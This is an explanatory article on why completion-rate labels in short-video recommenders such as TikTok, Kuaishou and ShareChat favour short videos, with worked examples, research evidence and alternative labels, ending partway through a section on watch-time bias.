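# Completion rate as a target for video recommenders: why it favours short clickbait, and what can replace it

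## What does a video recommender predict, and where does completion come in?

A video recommender is software that chooses which videos a person sees next on a service such as TikTok, YouTube, Instagram or Kuaishou, a large Chinese short-video app. It estimates how the person would react to each available video, for example whether they would watch it to the end, skip it or like it, and puts the videos with the best estimates first. Short-video services usually show the videos in a feed, where one video fills the screen and plays automatically until the viewer swipes to the next.

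Completion is one of the reactions these systems predict. Literally, it means that a viewer reached the end of a video, but a company may count a video as completed earlier, such as at the halfway point. Services differ in how much weight they give completion when ranking videos, and companies rarely disclose that weight.

### One video's path through the feed

Suppose someone uploads a 40-second cooking video, and a viewer opens the app an hour later. The service has far more videos than it could examine closely for each viewer, so it uses quick, rough models first and more accurate ones afterwards.

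A video recommender begins by gathering candidates. On TikTok, only videos that have passed content moderation can enter this pool. Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, explained one common method when it published the principles of its algorithm on 30 March 2025. According to TechNode's *ByteDance's Douyin reveals algorithm amid government push to tackle online platform issues* (2025), one neural network turns what the company knows about the viewer into a string of numbers, a second does the same for each video, and the system fetches the videos whose numbers are closest to the viewer's. A lightweight model may then narrow the pool. In Meta's *Facebook Video AI system*, a public description last updated in March 2025, about 1,000 videos remain after this step and the top 200 receive a full score. For Instagram's short videos, that number is about 100, according to Meta's *Instagram Reels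 Chaining AI system*.

If the cooking video is still a candidate, larger models now estimate how likely this viewer is to react to it in several ways. TikTok's list includes liking, sharing, commenting, following the author, marking the video "Not Interested", skipping it, finishing it and spending a certain amount of time on it. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, updated in June 2026, has a similar list, with "watch a reel to completion" as a separate prediction. One input to that prediction is how many times other people have watched the reel to completion, so the behaviour of early viewers affects a video's chances of being shown to later ones.

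The system then has to combine its many estimates into a single ranking score. *An End-to-End Multi-objective Ensemble Ranking Framework for Video Recommendation* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Kuaishou, says this is usually done with a formula, which most companies design by hand. The formula uses several estimates because people show approval in different ways. On Kuaishou, viewers who enjoy film and television clips tend to watch for longer, while viewers who enjoy music clips tend to like, follow and save. The estimates can also conflict. The Kuaishou team repeatedly built models that were better in offline tests at predicting both watch time and interactions such as likes, but when the models were used with real users, watch time rose and interactions fell.

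Re-ranking comes last. TikTok checks whether neighbouring videos in the planned feed are too similar, for example because they use the same sound, and replaces some of them. It also applies fixed rules, such as not recommending videos from accounts of people under 16.

The viewer watches the cooking video for 20 seconds and swipes on, and the service logs the play. *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (Gulevskaia, Trapeznikov and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Russian technology company VK, represents such a record as five items: the viewer, the video, the context in which it was shown, its length, and the watch time, or how many seconds the viewer spent on it. From each record, engineers derive a label, the value that a model should learn to predict for that play, such as 1 for "completed" and 0 for "not completed". The models then train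 on the new labels. Kuaishou's ranking model trains continually while it serves viewers. The model at ShareChat, an Indian social media company, updated after every interaction, according to *Formulating Video Watch Success Signals for Recommendations on Short Video Platforms* (Saket, Velugoti and Mehrotra).

*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), an audit of TikTok, gives an idea of how strongly this loop acts on one person's feed. Researchers copied an account with an established taste for cooking videos onto six devices. Two kept watching cooking videos, two skipped them (an implicit signal, which the system infers from behaviour), and two rejected them with an explicit signal, a direct statement from the user. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed on the devices that kept watching and 16% on those that skipped. With explicit rejection, its share did not differ significantly from that of an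 account with no personalisation. Explicit rejection did not reduce a topic more than skipping did on every topic or in every run, but in this experiment viewing behaviour alone was enough to sustain a topic's share of the feed or roughly halve it.

### Why feeds turned from clicks to viewing

Older video sites used a simpler signal. They showed a list of titles and thumbnails and treated a click as a sign of interest. According to YouTube's own history of its recommender, a person looking for footage of a Wimbledon match would click on a video whose title and thumbnail promised it, find somebody in a bedroom talking about the match, and click on the next one. Each of those clicks counted as a success. YouTube added watch time to its signals in 2012, and views immediately dropped by 20%.

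Viewers of autoplay feeds watch or skip each video instead of choosing one from a set, so the system has to learn from the time they spend, as *Alleviating Video-length Effect for Micro-video Recommendation* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) points out. Click-through rate, the share of showings that lead to a click, has no clear meaning when every showing starts a play. Kuaishou's engineers ran into this problem when reusing a YouTube method that needed clicks. In *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (2022), they used a watch-time cut-off instead, counting a play as positive if it lasted longer than 60% of all plays.

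Likes and shares are still available in autoplay feeds and look like better evidence of approval than seconds watched, but people seldom use them. Saket and colleagues sampled a week of activity on a ShareChat app with 200 million users and compared each signal with successful video plays, meaning those that passed a set threshold. For every 100 successful plays there were about 11 likes, 8 favourites and 3 shares, and for every 10,000 there were 4 comments. *PersonaAct* (2026) recorded similarly low rates in a log of 1,719 plays, though these came from only two people, too few to generalise from. They liked 6.5% of the videos and commented on or shared 0.3%.

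A model trained only on shares would have few positive examples, and a missing share would be hard to interpret, since most people who enjoy a video do not share it. Every play, however, produces a watch time, even if it is close to zero. So companies use viewing as a proxy for viewer satisfaction, which they cannot easily measure.

### What a 20-second play of a 40-second video counts as

The logged play has a watch time of 20 seconds. Dividing that by the video's length, 40 seconds, gives a watch ratio of 0.5. The ratio can go above 1 because people replay videos or let them loop. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) reports plays with ratios above 1 in its data, along with 21% of interactions that had no watch time.

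Engineers turn each play into a yes-or-no label by choosing a completion threshold, the share of the video a viewer must watch for the play to count as a success. So 20 seconds of viewing can count as a success or not, depending on the threshold and the length of the video.

| Rule for success | What it requires for this video | Label for the 20-second play |
|---|---|---|
| At least 25% of the video | 10 seconds | 1 |
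| At least 50% | 20 seconds | 1 |
| More than 50% | over 20 seconds | 0 |
| 100% | 40 seconds | 0 |
| More than 30 seconds, whatever the length | over 30 seconds | 0 |

The two rows at 50% differ only in how they treat a play that reaches exactly 50%. ShareChat describes its 50% label as watching "at least" half, but the formula beside it requires more than half. The last row is an absolute threshold, which Facebook uses for one of its Video predictions. Instagram also has a relative threshold, predicting whether a person will watch more of a reel than 95% of the users who watched reels of the same length.

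The model learns to output the probability that the label is 1. In the notation of Gulevskaia and colleagues, slightly simplified, a completion model estimates Pr(Y > ρd | x), where Y is the watch time, d the video's length, ρ the completion threshold and x everything the system knows about the viewer, the video and the context. An absolute threshold replaces ρd with a fixed number of seconds τ, giving Pr(Y > τ | x). Because ρd grows with the video's length, completion labels tend to favour short videos. At ρ = 0.5, a view must last more than 5 seconds to count as a completion of a 10-second clip, but more than 5 minutes for a 10-minute video.

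A yes-or-no label loses information. With the threshold at 100%, a viewer who leaves after one second and a viewer who leaves after 39 both get a 0. In practice the loss is smaller than it sounds. *Counteracting Duration Bias in Video Recommendation via Counterfactual Watch Time* (2024) reports that, among videos of a single length, such as 30 seconds, most viewers either skip the video or watch all of it. Plays that stop in the middle, like the 20-second play, are therefore unusual.

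Quan and colleagues define completion rate as the number of completed plays of a video divided by its total number of plays. If 200 people play the cooking video and 60 watch to the end, its completion rate is 30%. Other papers use almost the same name for a different quantity. In *Uncovering User Interest from Biased and Noised Watch Time in Video Recommendation* (2023), "Play Complete Rate" means the watch ratio, which is watch time divided by video length for a single play.

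Average watch ratio and completion rate can differ for the same video. If two people each watch 20 seconds of a 40-second video, the average watch ratio is 50% and the completion rate at a 100% threshold is zero. If one person instead watches everything and the other leaves immediately, both measures are 50%. A reader who sees "completion rate" in a paper needs to check which of the two it refers to.

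### What TikTok says it weighs

In the current version of "How TikTok recommends videos #ForYou", a post first published in June 2020, TikTok (2023) explains that it weights factors by their value to the user. It gives finishing a longer video as an example of a strong indicator of interest, and the viewer and creator being in the same country as an example of a weak one.

The word "longer" suggests that TikTok does not treat finishing a 7-second clip and finishing a 3-minute video as equal evidence, but the post does not explain how the system distinguishes them. TikTok's later, undated introduction to its recommender lists video length as an input. Neither document gives any weights.

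Outsiders have tried to infer the weights from the feed itself. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal ran more than 100 automated accounts, each with assigned interests, and concluded that time spent on a video, repeat viewings and pauses counted most. According to Popular Science's *A look inside TikTok’s seemingly all-knowing algorithm*, a TikTok spokesperson replied that the accounts did not behave like real users, who have diverse interests. The objection is fair, but it concerns how narrow the feeds became more than which signals shaped them.

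The European Commission also treats viewing time as an important signal. In preliminary findings published in 2026, it said it wanted TikTok to stop relying on viewing time to recommend videos and to give more weight to preferences users state openly, according to tv3.lt's *ES kaltina „TikTok“ sukūrus algoritmą, kuris sukuria „triušių urvus“*. TikTok can respond before the Commission makes a final decision.

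### The formula in the 2021 document

The most specific public information about TikTok's ranking score came from a leak. In December 2021 The New York Times reported on an internal document called "TikTok Algo 101", which TikTok's engineers in Beijing had written for colleagues without technical training. A spokeswoman confirmed that it was authentic. The formula, as Gizmodo reprinted it, is:

Plike × Vlike + Pcomment × Vcomment + Eplaytime × Vplaytime + Pplay × Vplay

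The Times did not define the terms. *What Makes TikTok Tick*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, offers a reading in which P stands for a predicted probability, E for an estimated quantity and V for the value that the company places on the behaviour. On that reading the four terms are:

- the chance that this viewer likes the video, times the value of a like;
- the chance that the viewer comments, times the value of a comment;
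- the expected watch time, times the value of each unit of it;
- the chance that the viewer plays the video, times the value of a play.

Later evidence supports this. According to Pandaily's *China's Next Wave*, Douyin has publicly explained that its system multiplies the predicted probability of an action by the action's "value weight" to get a priority score. Gizmodo took "playtime" to mean the length of the video, which is probably a mistake, because a video's length would not need estimating and Popular Science describes the same ingredient as time spent on a clip.

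In an invented example, a like is worth 10 points, a comment 20, a second of watch time 0.1 and a play 1. For the cooking video, the system predicts a 5% chance of a like, a 0.2% chance of a comment, 18 seconds of watch time and a 60% chance of a play. The score is 0.5 + 0.04 + 1.8 + 0.6 = 2.94. A rival video has an 8% chance of a like but only 12 seconds of expected watch time, with the other estimates unchanged. It scores 0.8 + 0.04 + 1.2 + 0.6 = 2.64, so it ranks lower. If a like is worth 40 points instead of 10, the cooking video scores 4.44 and the rival 5.04, so the order flips even though viewers behave the same way. The ranking therefore depends on the V terms, whose values the document, as reported, does not give.

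The formula has no term called "completion". The closest are expected watch time and the play term, though it is unclear what the play term measures, since every video in an autoplay feed plays. ShareChat's engineers use "video play" to mean a play that passes a set threshold. TikTok's engineers may have meant something similar, but no public source confirms it.

The formula is not a reliable description of TikTok today. The document called the equation "highly simplified" and the real one "much more complicated", and it described adjustments that the equation leaves out, such as a penalty for videos that ask viewers for likes. The formula also dates back to at least January 2021, when a Chinese guide containing it, evidently about Douyin, was already circulating, according to a finding by the news site Protocol relayed in Pixel Envy's *That Secret TikTok Document Obtained by the New York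 Times*. A joint venture with mostly American investors took over TikTok's US business in January 2026, and the deal was meant to give it oversight of the US recommendation algorithm, according to menow.fr's *TikTok vendu aux Américains* (2026).

The social network X has published scoring code, but TikTok publishes no weights. TikTok lists finishing a video among its predictions, so a completion term very probably enters its current score, though only the company knows how much weight it has.

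## Why does a completion threshold favour short videos?

A longer video must be watched for more seconds to reach the same completion threshold, which gives short videos an advantage. Saket and colleagues note that people are more likely to watch 10 seconds of a 20-second video than 200 seconds of a 400-second one, though both plays reach 50%.

### The same interest at different lengths

*Counteracting Duration Bias in Video Recommendation via Counterfactual Watch Time* defines a viewer's "counterfactual watch time", T, as the number of seconds they would watch if the video were long enough. A real video may end before then, so the service logs whichever is smaller, T or the video's length D. If someone would have watched for 50 seconds but the video lasts 30, the service logs 30 seconds.

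Let q be the completion threshold, such as 0.5. The label is 1 when the viewer stays for at least qD seconds, so

Pr(label = 1) = Pr(T ≥ qD)

Suppose that T depends on the viewer's interest and not on the length of the video. Making the video longer then raises the threshold, qD, and leaves T unchanged, so the probability that T reaches the threshold either stays the same or falls. This holds for any distribution of T.

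Calculating the size of the effect requires a distribution for T. The simplest choice is the exponential, in which the viewer's chance of leaving in the next second is the same however long they have already watched. If the mean of T is m seconds, the probability of staying at least t seconds is e^(−t/m), and the probability of a positive label is e^(−qD/m). The table uses q = 0.5 and m = 20, so a viewer who is still watching has about a 5% chance of leaving in the next second. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from any service's data.

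| Video length | Chance of reaching 50% | Expected watch time | Chance of passing 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.78 | 7.9 seconds | 0 |
| 60 seconds | 0.22 | 19.0 seconds | 0.37 |
| 180 seconds | 0.01 | 20.0 seconds | 0.37 |

The viewer is equally interested in all three videos, yet the 10-second one is about 70 times as likely as the 180-second one to get a positive label. A recommender that ranked by this probability would put the shortest video first.

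Expected watch time, which is m(1 − e^(−D/m)) under the same assumption, favours long videos instead. The 10-second video cannot collect more than 10 seconds from one play, even from a viewer who would have watched for a minute. *Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2025), a paper from TikTok's parent company ByteDance, describes the result as a tendency to over-recommend long videos regardless of true interest. In the exponential model, extra length adds almost no watch time once a video is several times longer than the viewer is willing to stay, so the 60-second and 180-second videos score nearly the same. The penalty under a completion threshold keeps growing with length, because each added second increases the time a viewer must watch to reach the threshold.

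The penalty also depends on where the company sets the threshold q. At q = 0.1, the 10-second video is about 1.3 times as likely as the 60-second one to get a positive label. At q = 0.5 it is 3.5 times as likely, and at q = 1, 12 times.

### Do real viewers behave like this?

The exponential assumption has some support. *SWaT*, a Meta-led paper (Yang, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024), models a "focused" viewer who decides each second whether to stop or continue. If the chance of stopping never changes, watch times follow a geometric distribution, which is the exponential counted in whole seconds. But because a viewer's interest varies as a video goes on, the paper's working model divides playing time into stretches and estimates a separate probability of continuing for each one.

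Engineers at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media app, found that an exponential curve works for quick skips, which pile up near zero, but fails for other viewing (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *Multi-Granularity Distribution Modeling for Video Watch Time Prediction via Exponential-Gaussian Mixture Network*). Other viewing produces separate peaks, such as the cluster of finished plays mentioned earlier. A beauty video had a further peak from replays, and a compilation of film scenes lost viewers at the cuts between scenes.

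These complications change the probabilities more than their ordering. Suppose that half of all viewers stay for 3 seconds on average and the other half for 37, which keeps the overall mean at 20. The chances of reaching 50% become 0.53, 0.22 and 0.04 for the three lengths. The 10-second video is then 12 times as likely as the 180-second one to earn a positive label, instead of 70 times. Early exits would remove the advantage completely only if viewers decided in the first moments whether to leave or stay to the end, whatever the video's length.

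### When the advantage disappears

The most important assumption is that T does not depend on D, and it can fail. Someone who wants to learn a recipe may watch for three minutes because the recipe takes that long, and a creator with more material can keep giving viewers reasons to stay.

In the exponential model, the chance of completion depends only on D/m, the ratio of the video's length to the mean staying time. If mean staying time grows in proportion to length, videos of all lengths have the same chance of passing a completion threshold. For example, a 10-second video with a mean staying time of 8 seconds and a 120-second video with a mean of 96 seconds both have a 0.54 chance of reaching 50%. Short videos have an advantage if staying time grows more slowly than length, and long videos have one if it grows faster.

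In *DVR*, a paper from Tsinghua University and Tencent, Zheng, Yi and colleagues (2022) suggest that viewers usually decide whether to keep watching after seeing a certain fraction of a video. If all viewers did this, watch time would grow in proportion to length, and completion would favour neither short nor long videos. Quan and colleagues also found that average watch time on Kuaishou and on WeChat's video service rises almost in a straight line with length.

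Watch time can, however, rise in a straight line with video length without rising in proportion to it. If average watch time were 3 seconds plus 30% of the video's length, a 10-second video would have an average watch ratio of 60% and a 100-second video one of 33%. Zheng and colleagues' own WeChat data have this shape, with higher watch ratios for short videos. Rising watch time is also weak evidence of rising interest, since watch time in the table above rises with length while interest stays fixed. All of these averages come from plays that a recommender had already chosen, so they do not show how long the same people would have watched other videos.

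### A clip against a longer video that holds attention better

A completion threshold favours the shorter video when interest is equal, and it can do so even when the viewer would stay much longer with the other one. For example, suppose staying times are again exponential, with an invented mean T of 8 seconds for a 10-second clip and 60 seconds for a 120-second video.

| Measure | 10-second clip | 120-second video | Ranked first |
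|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching 50% | 0.54 | 0.37 | Clip |
| Chance of reaching 100% | 0.29 | 0.14 | Clip |
| Expected watch ratio | 0.57 | 0.43 | Clip |
| Expected watch time | 5.7 seconds | 51.9 seconds | Video |
| Chance of passing 20 seconds | 0 | 0.72 | Video |
| Completions (at 50%) per minute of viewing | 5.6 | 0.4 | Clip |

The viewer would watch the longer video for 7.5 times as long as the clip, but the clip needs only 5 seconds of viewing to reach the threshold, while the video needs 60. All three measures that divide by length favour the clip, so replacing the yes-or-no label with the watch ratio would not help. Five seconds also gives a viewer little time to notice that an opening was misleading.

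The longer video does not necessarily deserve to rank first, because people who watch for longer do not always value the video more. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026), a paper on YouTube Shorts, points out that a short watch may mean the video satisfied the viewer quickly, while a long one may be passive consumption. Someone can value an 8-second joke more than a minute of a video they only half watched. But a completion threshold favours the joke because viewers need to watch fewer seconds to reach it, whether or not they valued the joke more.

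The last row of the table matters because people can watch more short videos in the same amount of time. If swiping takes no time, a person can play about 105 clips like this one in ten minutes, and 56 of those plays pass the threshold. In the same ten minutes, they can play between 11 and 12 of the longer videos, with about 4 completions. The clip is about 1.5 times as likely to be completed in a single play, but it yields 13 times as many completions over a fixed period. A company that judged a new ranking model by completions per user would therefore see a large improvement even if the model only chose shorter videos.

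Counting watch time per play has the opposite flaw of favouring long videos. The longer video gets nine times as much watch time per play, although ten minutes spent on either kind adds the same amount to total watch time. To keep length from distorting their comparisons, Quan and colleagues evaluate recommenders on lists with the same total playing time instead of the same number of videos.

Completion is only one term in a ranking score, so it may not settle the order. Suppose a score contains only the chance of reaching 50% and the expected watch time. The clip then outranks the longer video only if the company values one completion at 276 seconds of watch time or more. For the equally interesting videos of 10 and 60 seconds in the earlier example, the break-even value is 20 seconds. A modest completion term can therefore decide between videos of similar appeal without lifting a weak clip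 above a much stronger long video. Outsiders cannot work out how often either happens without knowing the companies' weights.

Facebook changed its ranking to avoid penalising longer videos. Bapna and Park (2017) explained in *Updating How We Account For Video Completion Rates* that finishing a longer video is a bigger commitment than finishing a shorter one, so the company began to give "percent completion", its name for the watch ratio, more weight as videos get longer.

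### What a yes-or-no label leaves out

The information that a yes-or-no label discards depends partly on the video's length. Watching 5 seconds of the 10-second clip produces a 1, and so does letting it loop four times. Watching 59 seconds of the 120-second video produces a 0, although that is almost 12 times as long as 5 seconds.

*Counteracting Duration Bias* describes two people who both watch a 30-second video to the end, one who has had enough and one who would have kept watching. Their records are identical, so no calculation on the logged watch time can distinguish the two viewers. The shorter the video, the more often it ends before the viewer would have stopped, so a completed short video is weaker evidence of interest than a completed long one. In the paper's data from Kuaishou and WeChat, longer completed videos drew likes and forwards from a larger share of viewers, which fits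 this explanation.

A recommender can predict the whole distribution of watch times and compute each measure from it. Gulevskaia and colleagues show that one such model can supply the expected watch time, the chance that a viewer passes any number of seconds or any share of the length, and the uncertainty of the prediction. Its predictions could fill in every row of the clip-and-video table. A model trained only on the 50% label could not estimate the chance that a viewer passes 20 seconds, because its training data does not contain that information.

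The VK team measured the gain with AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. At predicting which plays would pass 90% of a video's length, a model that predicted only the average watch time reached an AUC of 0.657, and the distribution model reached 0.708. But if a company still ranks by the chance of passing 90%, a more accurate estimate of that chance favours short videos just as much.

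Engineers can also use several yes-or-no labels. *Leveraging Watch-time Feedback for Short-Video Recommendations* (Zhang, Zang and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Kuaishou, defines an "effective view" as a play whose watch time reaches the median of all plays, and a "long view" as one that reaches the 75th percentile. When engineers compute these cut-offs over videos of every length, each is a fixed number of seconds, which longer videos reach more easily. Combining these labels with a completion label, which favours short videos, cancels the two biases only if the weights happen to balance, and weights that suit 30-second videos may not suit 3-minute ones.

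### How a model learns length as a shortcut

A model can predict completion well without knowing anything about a viewer's taste. Suppose a log contains equal numbers of plays of the 10-, 60- and 180-second videos from the first table, where interest is the same throughout. A model that used only video length would have an AUC of about 0.88. It would look like an excellent recommender on most tests, but it would have learned only that short videos are easier to finish.

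A model learns to rely on video length because doing so reduces its error in predicting completion. The service knows a video's exact length as soon as it is uploaded. Evidence about taste is harder to get, since a new video has no viewing history and a new user has shown no preferences. When that evidence is scarce, the model predicts completion largely from length.

People are more likely to reach the halfway point of a short video, and the model predicts this correctly. The distortion comes from using that probability as a stand-in for interest, so better models and more data do not solve it.

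Chang and colleagues' work on YouTube Shorts gives some idea of how well background facts such as length predict completion. One part of their model receives only the video's length, the viewer's general habits and the context of the session. The other is meant to capture what remains, including the viewer's preference for the video. On PR-AUC, a measure from 0 to 1 of how well a model picks out positive cases, the first part alone scored 0.31 for completion, the second alone 0.66, and the two together 0.67. Most of the predictive power therefore came from the second part. But that part also had access to the video's length, and although the training method discouraged it from relying on length, the scores don't cleanly separate the effects of length and preference.

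The existing YouTube Shorts model scored 0.69 for predicting completion, slightly better overall than the new model. But the new model did better on videos over 60 seconds and worse on shorter ones. The team concluded that the existing model often raised its overall scores by "exploiting short-video heuristics", such as the higher completion rates of short videos. The comparison by length fits that explanation, though other differences between the two models could have contributed.

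The shortcut is easier to see in models that predict watch time, where it favours long videos. Zheng and colleagues trained seven recommendation models to predict watch time on WeChat data. The predictions rose more steeply with length than the actual watch times did, so the models exaggerated a pattern already in the data. The team then added up the watch time of each model's top recommendations. Six of the seven scored between 202 and 206, while a rule that always put the longest videos first, regardless of the viewer, scored 203. With completion as the target, the equivalent rule would put the shortest videos first.

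### How retraining can amplify the advantage

A recommender trains on reactions to videos it chose. According to *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026), this cycle lets small distortions build up. In a feed that ranks by completion, the model gives short videos higher scores, the service shows them more often, and the next log contains more plays of short videos and fewer of long ones.

Whether the advantage then grows depends on which data the model uses from the log. Suppose a service starts by showing equal numbers of the 10-second clips and the 120-second videos from the earlier example, then divides each round's plays in proportion to the number of completions each kind collected in the previous round. The clips get 59% of plays in the second round. They now have more plays as well as a higher completion rate, so their share of completions grows further. They have 87% of plays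 after five updates and 98% after ten.

If the service instead divides plays in proportion to the completion *rate*, the clips get 59% in the second round and in every later round. Their advantage does not grow, because showing a video more often does not in itself raise its rate. Real systems use both totals and rates. Meta's count of a reel's completed plays is a total, though a model can correct it if it also has the number of times the service showed the reel.

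Uneven exposure can also reinforce itself by affecting how accurate the predictions are. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* points out that models predict better for video lengths on which they have more data, and that the lengths shown most often can dominate what a model learns. In a completion-driven feed, these would be the short ones. If the model underestimates a long video, the service rarely shows it and so collects few plays that could correct the estimate. Similarly, if a person would enjoy ten-minute documentaries but is never shown one, the log contains no evidence of that interest. Showing some videos regardless of their scores would produce the missing evidence, but viewers would skip some of them.

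Most evidence that such loops amplify a bias concerns popularity. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020) simulated users and recommenders influencing each other over time. The loop amplified the advantage of popular items and generally affected users from the minority group more strongly. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) simulated online shopping and found that periodic retraining concentrated purchases on fewer items under most recommendation methods. Whether retraining also made users more alike depended on the method. These results make amplification plausible for video length, but neither study modelled watch time, and a simulation's results depend on its assumptions about how people react.

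*Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) cites a survey in which 115 of 127 studies tested their methods offline without updating the model. Such tests can measure how much a trained model favours short videos, but not whether that bias grows with each retraining.

The closest observation from a working video service comes from Kuaishou, whose target was watch time. Over 11 months, the service's impressions (the number of times it showed videos) shifted progressively towards longer videos. The company's engineers attribute the shift to the watch-time goal and warn that the feedback loop amplifies it. Their chart shows only the change in impressions for each video length, so it cannot separate the loop's effect from that of other possible causes, such as people uploading more long videos.

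## Does this happen on real platforms?

This probably does happen, but nobody has published a good measurement of how large the effect is on a big service. ShareChat's engineers found in their logs that a 50% completion label favours short videos, and Facebook adjusted its ranking to stop penalising long ones. The online fashion retailer Zalando dropped a model trained on a 50% threshold partly because it favoured short videos in a live test. Services that rank by watch time have reported the opposite problem, a bias towards long videos.

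### ShareChat's comparison of labels

The most detailed public comparison of viewing labels comes from Saket and colleagues, who used a week of ShareChat data covering 41.3 million users and 14.5 million videos in Hindi. They gave every play two labels. The 50% label counted a play as a success if the viewer watched more than half of the video, and the 20-second label counted it as a success if the viewer watched for more than 20 seconds. When they plotted the share of successes against video length, short videos succeeded much more often under the 50% label, and long videos succeeded more often under the 20-second label. Both charts used the same plays, so only the definition of success can explain the difference.

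The team also built labels that were meant to depend less on length. One counts a play as a success if its watch time exceeds the logarithm of the video's length plus one. With natural logarithms, that is 2.4 seconds for a 10-second video and 6 seconds for a 400-second one, so the label mainly separates quick skips from everything else. Other labels give each play a number instead of a yes or no. The most successful of these, which the team called RLTPW, is

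√log(1 + watch time × watch percentile)

where the percentile is the play's rank among plays of videos of the same length, to the nearest second. The logarithm and the square root keep very long plays from dominating.

To test the labels, the engineers trained a simple recommendation model on each one, using only the viewer's identity, the video's identity and the label. From seven days of data, each model learned 32 numbers for each viewer and each video, and it recommended the videos whose numbers were closest to the viewer's. The engineers then checked the recommendations against one further day of activity. The table gives recall, the proportion of the videos people liked, shared or saved as favourites that the model had recommended to them.

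| Label used for training | Likes | Shares | Favourites |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50% of the video | 0.394 | 0.529 | 0.489 |
| Yes or no, with a separate threshold for each length group | 0.383 | 0.506 | 0.459 |
| Yes or no, with the logarithmic threshold | 0.405 | 0.549 | 0.510 |
| Watch time, compressed | 0.410 | 0.551 | 0.506 |
| Watch percentile, compressed | 0.410 | 0.554 | 0.511 |
| Watch time × percentile, compressed (RLTPW) | 0.413 | 0.556 | 0.511 |

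RLTPW found about 5% more of the liked videos than the 50% label did, but it is hard to credit that gain to removing length bias. The label based on watch time alone doesn't correct for length, yet its recall of likes was only 0.002 lower than RLTPW's. The yes-or-no label with a separate threshold for each length group does correct for length, and it performed worse than the 50% label. The table has no row for the 20-second label, so it cannot show whether a completion threshold is better or worse than a fixed number of seconds.

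The engineers also checked whether the labels correlated with retention, meaning whether a user returned after one, three or seven days. The correlation was about 0.09 for the next day and 0.12 after a week. Squaring these figures shows that the labels account for about 1% of the variation in retention. Labels built on percentiles did better than those built on thresholds, but Saket and colleagues warn that the correlation does not show causation. Heavy users of an app tend to watch more and come back more often, whatever the label.

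The choice of label also changed which subjects the model recommended. News and politics videos on ShareChat are longer than those in other categories, and the model trained on RLTPW recommended them more often than the model trained on the 50% label. A completion threshold can therefore work against subjects whose videos tend to be long. The team took the shift as a sign that RLTPW is less biased by length, but some of it could be a new bias in favour of long videos. RLTPW still contains raw watch time, so if two plays both rank in the middle for their length, the play of the longer video usually gets the higher value.

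The paper seems to contradict itself on the 20-second label. In the logs, the label favoured longer videos, as one would expect. But in describing what the trained models recommended, the team writes that a "threshold-based label" favours shorter videos, as the percentage label does. Several of the labels use thresholds, so this may refer to a different one. The abstract fits the result from the logs better, as it describes simple labels as pushing recommendations towards very short or very long videos.

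The whole comparison was offline, and Saket and colleagues left live testing to future work. This especially limits the recall figures, because people could only like videos that ShareChat's existing recommender had shown them. A model got no credit for finding a good video that the existing recommender had missed.

### Facebook's correction in 2017

In January 2017, Facebook began giving the watch ratio more weight for longer videos. Bapna and Park wrote that Facebook expected most Pages, the accounts of businesses and public figures, to see no significant change in distribution. Longer videos that people spent time watching might get a "slight increase", and some shorter videos a "slight dip". The change did not apply to advertisements.

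The announcement contains no measurements, so it is unclear why Facebook expected a small effect. The watch ratio was one of several signals, along with how long people watched, whether they turned on the sound and whether they opened the video in full screen, so correcting it alone might not change the ranking of many videos. The correction may have been mild. Facebook also had a reason to reassure its readers, who depended on it for distribution.

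### A live test at Zalando

*Short-Form Video Recommendations with Multimodal Embeddings* (Dzhoha, Mirylenka and colleagues, 2025) describes a feed of short videos that Zalando added to its shopping service. At first the feed showed the newest videos while the team collected data on what people watched. The team then trained a conventional model to predict whether a person would watch more than half of a video, and tested it on real users. Engagement rose only modestly. The model concentrated its recommendations on popular videos and showed "a strong bias toward short videos", so Zalando did not deploy it.

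The first training data came from a feed sorted by date, so the model's preference for short videos probably did not come from an earlier ranking system. The bias seems to have appeared with the first trained model, before repeated retraining could amplify it.

Zalando's next model used CLIP, which converts images and text into comparable strings of numbers, to match frames from each video with products the person had recently looked at. It did not learn from the 50% label. In a live test, the number of plays that reached half of the video rose by 50% (confidence interval 22% to 78%), and the share of started videos that got that far rose by 39%. The new feed was also much less skewed towards short videos. Favouring short videos is an easy way to raise completions, but matching videos to people's tastes seems to have worked better for Zalando.

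The comparison does not isolate the effect of the label, because the two models differ in almost everything, including their data and how they describe a video. Zalando also did not publish the lengths of the videos that either model showed. And it had deliberately limited the traffic to its new feed, so the first model had little data on individual tastes and may have relied more on length as a result. The same label might produce a weaker bias on a service with billions of plays a day.

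Research on larger services supports this. In *Counterfactual Video Recommendation for Duration Debiasing* (2023), Shisong Tang and colleagues describe "finish playing" labels as "overly biased towards short videos". They proposed a different yes-or-no label and a way to remove the direct effect of length, and tested both on two industrial datasets.

### The opposite bias under watch time

If the form of the label causes the bias, a service that ranks by watch time should drift towards long videos. Kuaishou's did over the 11 months described in the previous section. The chart in *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* covers a longer period than any other evidence here and comes from a real feed. But Kuaishou withheld the absolute numbers, so outsiders can't tell how much longer the average video became. There was also no comparison group with a different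 ranking target over the same months.

Zheng and colleagues made such a comparison, though only offline. They used data from WeChat's video service, in which the longest video was 60 seconds. They trained each recommendation model once to predict watch time and once to predict how many standard deviations a play's watch time was above or below the average for videos of similar length. The data and model designs stayed the same, so any difference in the recommendations came from the target.

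In two of the models, 60-second videos made up 52% and 56% of all recommendations when the target was watch time, and videos under 20 seconds made up less than 1.5%. With the length-adjusted target, the share of 60-second videos fell to 18% and 19%, and the share of videos under 20 seconds rose to about 9%.

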